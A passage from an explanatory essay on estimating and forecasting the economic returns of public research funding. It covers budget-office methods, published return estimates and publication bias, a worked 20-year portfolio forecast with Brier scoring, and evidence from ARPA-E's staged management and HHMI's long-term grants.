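The 7% annual rate in step 2 is much lower than the usual 16%, which measures how fast knowledge loses value to the firm that owns it. Other people can keep using an idea long after its owner stops profiting from it. To estimate how fast ideas become obsolete for everyone, Campbell and colleagues measured how quickly inventors stop citing old patents. They averaged four estimates, which ranged from about 4% to 12% a year.

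The other method follows the people and equipment that the money pays for. About 54% of federal non-defence research spending goes on labour. The office estimates how many extra researchers and doctoral graduates this spending would bring, and how much each adds to productivity. The productivity estimate comes mainly from a study of inventors who moved between countries, which the office adjusted for researchers who do not patent and for those born in the US.

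The table shows how much each federal dollar would add to US output between 2027 and 2056, at a discount rate of 7%.

| Method | If the government borrows the money | If it cuts other spending |
|---|---|---|
| Research as capital | $5.15 | $5.41 |
| People and equipment | $1.98 | $2.24 |
| Average of the two | $3.57 | $3.82 |

Campbell and colleagues give the two methods equal weight, and the estimated return from one is more than twice that from the other. The methods are less independent than they look, because both take key numbers from Fieldhouse and Mertens. Campbell and colleagues know of no other source that estimates how federal funding changes the number of researchers in the whole economy. They did compare Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimate of the effect on productivity with those of two other studies, one larger and one smaller.

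Over the first ten years, the gain in output is only 48 cents per dollar if the government borrows the money. The council's ministry could easily conclude from a ten-year review that the spending had failed. The spending also does not pay for itself in the federal budget. Higher output brings in more tax, but the programme also raises interest rates on the government's large debt. Over 30 years, each borrowed dollar adds about $2.32 to the total deficit, including interest.

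By law the office must give Congress a single figure, so the forecast has no range or probability. It would also be almost impossible to check, because the predicted effect is small and nobody will know what productivity would have been without the money. Under the capital method, the extra $30 billion a year raises productivity by at most 0.4%, a peak reached in 2047. That is less than three months of growth at the usual US rate of 1.8% a year. Campbell and colleagues assume that effects are proportional to spending, but say they have no basis for applying that assumption to increases above $30 billion a year.

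### Why the estimates differ so much

In *Estimating the U.S. Government's Return-on-Investment on Scientific Research & Development*, a research agenda from the Federation of American Scientists, Mohsin (2026) found that the evidence yields "wildly different estimates" depending on methods and data. The agenda came out of a February 2026 workshop of academics and policymakers. It lists as unsolved the problem of estimating what would have happened without the funding, which affects every figure in the table below. Mohsin thinks a credible answer may be impossible for basic science.

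| Source | Research covered | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|
| Griliches | Hybrid corn | At least 35–40% a year |
| Two studies of industrial innovations | 37 innovations | 71% a year (median) |
| Mansfield | Academic research | 28% a year |
| Jones and Summers, baseline | All US research and development | 67% a year, or $13.3 per dollar |
| Jones and Summers, with machines and buildings | The same | 20% a year, or $4.0 per dollar |
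| Fieldhouse and Mertens | US non-defence government research | 140–210% a year |
| Campbell and colleagues | The same | $3.57–3.82 per dollar over 30 years |

Estimates vary partly because studies count different things and differ on whether benefits last for 30 years or for ever. Some of the variation may come from publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish striking results and leave the rest unpublished. Suppose the true yearly return is 20%, and many teams estimate it with a standard error of 15 percentage points. If only statistically significant positive results are published, about a quarter of the teams will publish, and their average estimate will be 39%, almost double the true return, even if no team made a mistake.

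Publication bias is a greater danger for studies of spillovers between firms, whose results are often imprecise. Jones and Summers report that some of these studies found large gains from other firms' research and others found little or none. Their calculation is less exposed to this bias because it uses national totals and needs no significance test, but it credits all growth to research.

### What a past average can support

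In every estimate in the table, the benefits of research are well above its cost. This agreement is some evidence of a high return because the methods have different weaknesses. The return on hybrid corn is inflated by choosing a success to study, a bias that cannot affect a national total. The national calculation is inflated by assuming that research causes all growth, but the study of budget changes is not. A council that funds a large and varied portfolio can reasonably expect the total benefit to exceed the cost, and can give a range of about £2 to £13 in benefits to everyone per pound spent. It should add that the range comes mostly from US data on all kinds of research, so the uncertainty is greater for a purely fundamental portfolio.

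The range is also a guide to future returns only if they resemble past ones. Jones and Summers cite evidence that countries have needed more and more researchers to keep productivity growing at the same rate. If that continues, a pound spent in 2026 will buy less progress than a pound spent in 1960, and the historical average will overstate the return on new spending. A funder whose portfolio differs from the historical mix, for example because it funds only one field, has less reason to expect the historical return.

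None of these methods can help the council judge the bacteria grant, because a portfolio's average return would be the same whichever of its grants had succeeded.

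## A worked forecast for a 20-year horizon

Suppose a research council backs 200 fundamental projects in 2026, including the one on soil bacteria, and the finance ministry asks what they will have produced by 2046. Real funders have begun to describe their work in similar terms. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026) announced a "portfolio approach" meant to bring the US National Science Foundation the highest return on its money.

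Every input to the council's forecast is an assumption, and some have more evidence behind them than others.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of each project, all spent in 2026 | £1 million |
| Projects that eventually lead to a major application | 1% |
| Share of those applications that arrive by 2046 | Half |
| Least that a major application is worth to everyone, valued in 2046 | £500 million |
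| Tail exponent for the value of major applications | 1.5 |
| Discount rate | 3% |
| Projects succeed or fail independently of one another | Yes |

### Outcomes that someone can check

The council first has to decide what the forecast will count. It can't simply count "important results", because no rigorous measure of the quality of scientific output is widely accepted, as Faherty (2026) points out in *New Science's Report on the NSF*. The council could define a major application as a product, treatment or process that earns or saves at least £50 million in a single year, at 2026 prices, and that has a patent or regulatory file citing a paper from one of the grants. The citation shows that a project contributed, though the application might have existed without it.

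Even a precise forecast can become uncheckable if people stop collecting the data. Muehlhauser cites a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The two sources available for checking it disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. The council should therefore archive its list of grants and papers, name the patent databases it will use, and choose a substitute for each. It could also appoint judges for unclear cases, though Muehlhauser warns that this can be very expensive.

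Major applications will be rare, so the council also needs a more common outcome to forecast. It could count the projects with at least one paper cited in a patent by 2046, and assume that 10% will qualify.

### How many applications to expect

The 1% base rate is drawn loosely from the 101 highly promising papers that Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues followed in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003). By October 2002, about 20 years after publication, 27 of the technologies they described had reached a randomised trial, 19 had a trial with a favourable result and five had a licence. One was in extensive use, according to a later article by John Ioannidis quoted on the website Science-Based Medicine.

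One success in 101 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. The papers were unusually promising, so 1% may be too high for ordinary projects. But a project can produce several papers and may have uses outside medicine, which would raise its chance of success.

If each project has a 1% chance of eventually leading to a major application, the chance that at least one of the 200 does is

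1 − 0.99^200 = 87%

If half of the applications arrive by 2046, each project has a 0.5% chance by then, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.995^200 = 63%

The council can expect one major application by 2046 on average, with a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of exactly one, an 18% chance of two and an 8% chance of three or more. The assumed lag may be too short, since several of the histories that trace successful treatments and techniques back to earlier research found typical lags of about 25 years. If only a quarter of the applications arrive by 2046, the chance of at least one falls from 63% to 39%.

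Suppose an excellent reviewer can identify a project that is twice as likely as usual to lead to a major application. That project still has only a 2% chance of ever doing so, and a 1% chance by 2046. But if reviewers could fill all 200 places in the portfolio with such projects, the chance of at least one major application by 2046 would rise from 63% to 87%.

The 63% also depends on knowing that the base rate is 1%. Suppose the council thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%, which still averages 1%. The chance of at least one application by 2046 is then 18% at the lower rate and 84% at the higher one, or 51% overall. A real council should publish the 51%, but the example keeps the rate at 1% for simplicity.

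### What the applications might be worth

Under the Pareto law, with a minimum of £500 million and a tail exponent of 1.5, a major application is worth £1.5 billion on average. One application is expected by 2046, so the portfolio's mean value is also £1.5 billion. But there is a 72% chance that the total will be lower, so the mean is a poor guide to the likely outcome.

To find the median, *M*, the council can add up the chances of all the outcomes worth *M* or less. No applications is one of them, and so is a single application worth less than *M*. Two applications are worth at least £1 billion together, which turns out to be more than the median, so they don't enter the sum:

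0.367 + 0.369 × (1 − (500 / *M*)^1.5) = 0.5

This gives a median of about £670 million and an 80% range from zero to about £3.2 billion. The 10th percentile is zero because there is a 37% chance of no application. The 90th percentile depends on the sums of two or more applications.

The exponent of 1.5 is one of the weakest assumptions. Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, estimated exponents of around 0.7 from data on the financial returns to inventions and 3 to 5 from patent citations. A Pareto distribution with an exponent below 1 has no finite mean. Real values have a ceiling, which makes the mean finite, but it then depends on the ceiling chosen. With an exponent of 0.7, the average application would be worth about £10 billion if the ceiling were £1 trillion and about £22 billion if it were £10 trillion.

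The Pareto law may also be the wrong distribution. *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions* compared three distributions using the values owners gave for German patents, and the log-normal appeared to fit best. Both studies concern patented inventions, so they are only indirect evidence of what fundamental research is worth to everyone.

### What the delay costs

At a discount rate of 3%, the median falls to about £370 million, the mean to £830 million and the top of the 80% range to £1.8 billion, against a cost of £200 million. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

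| Assumption changed | Chance of at least one application by 2046 | Median value today | Mean value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | £370 million | £830 million |
| 2% of projects succeed instead of 1% | 87% | £980 million | £1,660 million |
| 0.5% of projects succeed | 39% | Zero | £415 million |
| Tail exponent of 1.1 | 63% | £420 million | £3,000 million |
| Tail exponent of 0.7 | 63% | £520 million | No finite value |
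| Discount rate of 7% | 63% | £170 million | £390 million |

The mean is most sensitive to the tail exponent, which hardly affects the median. The median depends most on the base rate, because halving the rate makes zero payoff more likely than not. Assuming a longer lag has the same effect. If only a quarter of applications arrive by 2046, the results match those in the 0.5% row.

The council can compare this with a calculation that starts from the whole economy. If all the benefits arrive 20 years late, the council has to divide Jones and Summers's benefit-cost ratio by (1 + *r*)^20, where *r* is the discount rate.

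| Discount rate | Ratio without delay | Ratio with a 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 22 | 12 |
| 5% | 13 | 5 |
| 7% | 9.5 | 2.5 |

Raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% cuts the delayed ratio in the growth calculation to a fifth of its value, but only halves the value of the 200 projects in the other calculation. The ratio falls further because the growth calculation also counts gains that continue forever after 2046, and a higher rate shrinks those too. The discount rate doesn't affect the number of discoveries in either calculation.

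With a 20-year delay at 3%, the growth calculation gives a value of about £2.5 billion for the council's £200 million, three times the mean from the project calculation. Part of the gap arises because the project calculation leaves out minor uses and applications after 2046. But the council could close the rest by raising the £500 million minimum, so agreement between the two calculations would be weak evidence that either is right.

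The delay also affects the choice between kinds of research. At a 3% discount rate, a benefit that arrives in 20 years has to be 1.8 times as large as an immediate one to be worth the same, and at 7% it has to be 3.9 times as large. Gerard adds that governments have a political reason to choose quick results, because they are unlikely to get credit for fundamental research soon enough to be rewarded for funding it.

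### Publishing the forecast and scoring it

The council could give the ministry the following forecast, with the table of assumptions attached:

There is a 63% chance that by 31 December 2046 at least one of the 200 projects will have contributed to a major application, as defined in advance. The expected number is one. The total value of these applications has a median of £370 million and a mean of £830 million in today's terms, with an 80% range from nothing to £1.8 billion. The projects cost £200 million. Patents will probably cite papers from 15 to 25 of the projects. The council cannot say which projects will lead to a major application. It will revise the forecast in 2036 and 2042 and score the original and each revision separately.

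By 2036, the council can check whether patents are citing its projects at the expected rate. In the study of promising papers, technologies that still had no published human study after 10 to 12 years rarely got one later. If most of the projects' papers appear around 2030, then in 2042 the council can largely write off the medical projects that still have no published human study.

The council would score its probabilities with the Brier score, a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. The forecast of 63% would score 0.14 if an application arrived and 0.40 if none did. Even if 63% were exactly right, its expected score would be 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. The council could therefore learn almost nothing about its skill from a single result.

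The 200 projects are more informative if reviewers give each one a probability of being cited in a patent. If 20 are cited, someone who said 10% for every project would get a Brier score of 0.09, and reviewers would have to score below that to show they can tell the projects apart. Muehlhauser suggests also comparing forecasters with a poll of broadly educated people taken at the time of the forecast. He notes that forecasters have more reason to try hard when several groups compete on the same questions.

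Nobody can score the £370 million in the same way, because economists in 2046 will still have to estimate what would have happened without the grants.

If no application arrives by 2046, how much the council should revise its forecast depends on how sure it was of its base rate. If it treats 1% as certain, the chance of at least one application after 2046 stays at about 63%. If it began with equal odds on 0.2% and 1.8%, the lack of applications makes the lower rate five times as likely as the higher one, and the chance of a later application drops from 51% to 29%.

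### Paying in stages

A council that cannot tell in advance which projects will succeed can start more of them and decide later which to continue. Suppose it has £200 million and spends half of it on the first quarter of the work in each of 400 projects, at £250,000 per project. The remaining £100 million is enough to finish about a third of them, at £750,000 each.

Without stages, the council would fully fund 200 projects and expect two eventual successes. The staged plan's 400 projects include four potential successes, so it does better only if the review keeps more than half of them while keeping a third of all projects. A random choice would keep only a third of the successes and do worse than the simple plan. To break even, the review needs an AUC of about 0.58. Scores for funded NIH applications reached 0.54 in picking out the more cited half, but a review after the first stage can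 use early results.

The right to stop or expand a project is a *real option*, and it is worth more when the outcome is more uncertain. This holds without the pricing formula that Sornette and Zajdenweber criticised, but only if early results contain information about the eventual payoff.

The best-documented example is ARPA-E, a US agency that funds risky energy technology. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), staff rate each project green, yellow or red every quarter and can change its targets, budget or length. At least 45% of projects had a target added or removed. The average budget rose by $0.2 million from $2.3 million, and projects ran an average of half a year longer than planned. Staff could also end projects early, but did so for only 25 of 440 completed projects.

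They had some reason to be patient. About a third of the projects rated red in one quarter had a better rating in the next. Some that were red for several quarters recovered and ran to the end, and a rule that stopped every project after two red quarters would have ended those too early.

Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, analysed ARPA-E's internal data and found that staff responded more to poor performance than to strong. When staff cut a project's budget or length, it was less likely to produce short-term results than a project that ended up a similar size without cuts. This suggests that staff could recognise weak projects, although the cuts themselves may have disrupted the work. Without a comparison group of projects that staff left alone, nobody can say how much active management added.

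ARPA-E's staff also had a lot of freedom in choosing projects. About half of those selected would not have been funded if the agency had gone by reviewers' scores alone, and among proposals with the same average score, staff tended to prefer those that divided the reviewers. The National Academies found no sign that projects chosen this way did worse, but too few projects had finished to test this properly.

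ARPA-E's record covers only a few years and provides little evidence about large payoffs. The think tank ITIF (2021) judged that the agency had limited success in helping inventions grow from proof of concept to commercial scale, partly because its awards were too small.

ARPA-E is also a doubtful model for fundamental research. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues concluded that its approach suits mission-driven research on young technologies. A microbiologist studying bacteria does not know what she will find, so she cannot promise a result by next spring as an engineer can promise a battery with a certain energy density. The Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research*, based on interviews and a survey about one funding programme, found that new ideas often came from exploration rather than from following a plan towards set results.

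Reviews can also eliminate the unusual projects that might produce the largest payoffs. Azoulay and Greenblatt, who studied more than 100,000 NIH grants, found that riskier work was less likely to be renewed, especially when the investigator was new. In 1980 NIH reviewers told Mario Capecchi to drop one of his three proposed projects, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it almost certain to fail. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway and in 2007 shared a Nobel Prize for the resulting technique. His case shows what a council could lose by stopping projects too readily, though one case can't show how often reviewers are wrong.

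### Funding people for longer

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US charity, chooses scientists instead of projects. It appoints them for several years, lets them change direction and is lenient at the first review. Its managers have to forecast which scientists will do well, but not which experiment will work.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, most of whom depended on NIH grants. They gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI scientists, then compared how each group's output changed. HHMI support was associated with 39% more papers overall and 97% more papers among the most cited 1%, though the second estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of about 23% to 215%. In a separate comparison, HHMI scientists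 published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. One would expect more successes and more failures if they were taking more risks.

The difference in output appeared only four or five years after appointment, so a funder that reviewed the scientists after three years would have seen no benefit.

This is some of the best evidence for long grants, but HHMI did not choose its scientists at random. Its judges may have recognised people who were about to do exceptional work anyway. HHMI scientists also had more money, and they did not publish more papers per dollar. Nintil, a blog on science and its funding, says the effect may be too large to be true and doubts that the model would work on a larger scale. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso also doubt that it would scale, because HHMI selects a small elite and relies on detailed feedback from leading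 scientists, whose time is limited.

The study can't separate the effect of longer grants from that of funding people rather than projects, because HHMI does both and also provides more money and better feedback. Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V* points out that a funder could support a person for one year or a project for 20. Funders have nevertheless acted on the idea that length matters. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Tham and Myers, 2023) quotes HHMI, the Wellcome Trust and the NIH on offering longer grants in the hope of bolder research.

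Funders can still end longer grants. HHMI ended about 16% of appointments after the first term and 28% of those that reached the end of a second, and gave the scientists two more years of funding while they looked for other support. That is a larger share than ARPA-E ended early, though HHMI's terms were longer and its reviews came at the end of each term. For the bacteria project, a first review in 2031 would make more sense than quarterly reviews, since the first paper is not due until 2030.

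Suppose the council gives 100 scientists £2 million each instead of funding 200 projects at £1 million, and that this doubles each grant's chance of producing a major application, as HHMI support roughly doubled the number of top papers. The expected number of major applications by 2046 is still one, and the chance of at least one is still 63%. The larger grants would do better only if they more than doubled the chance, and no study has measured whether they do so for practical applications. The council could test this by assigning eligible scientists to long or short grants by lottery and following both groups, but major applications are so rare that it would need thousands of grants to detect a difference.
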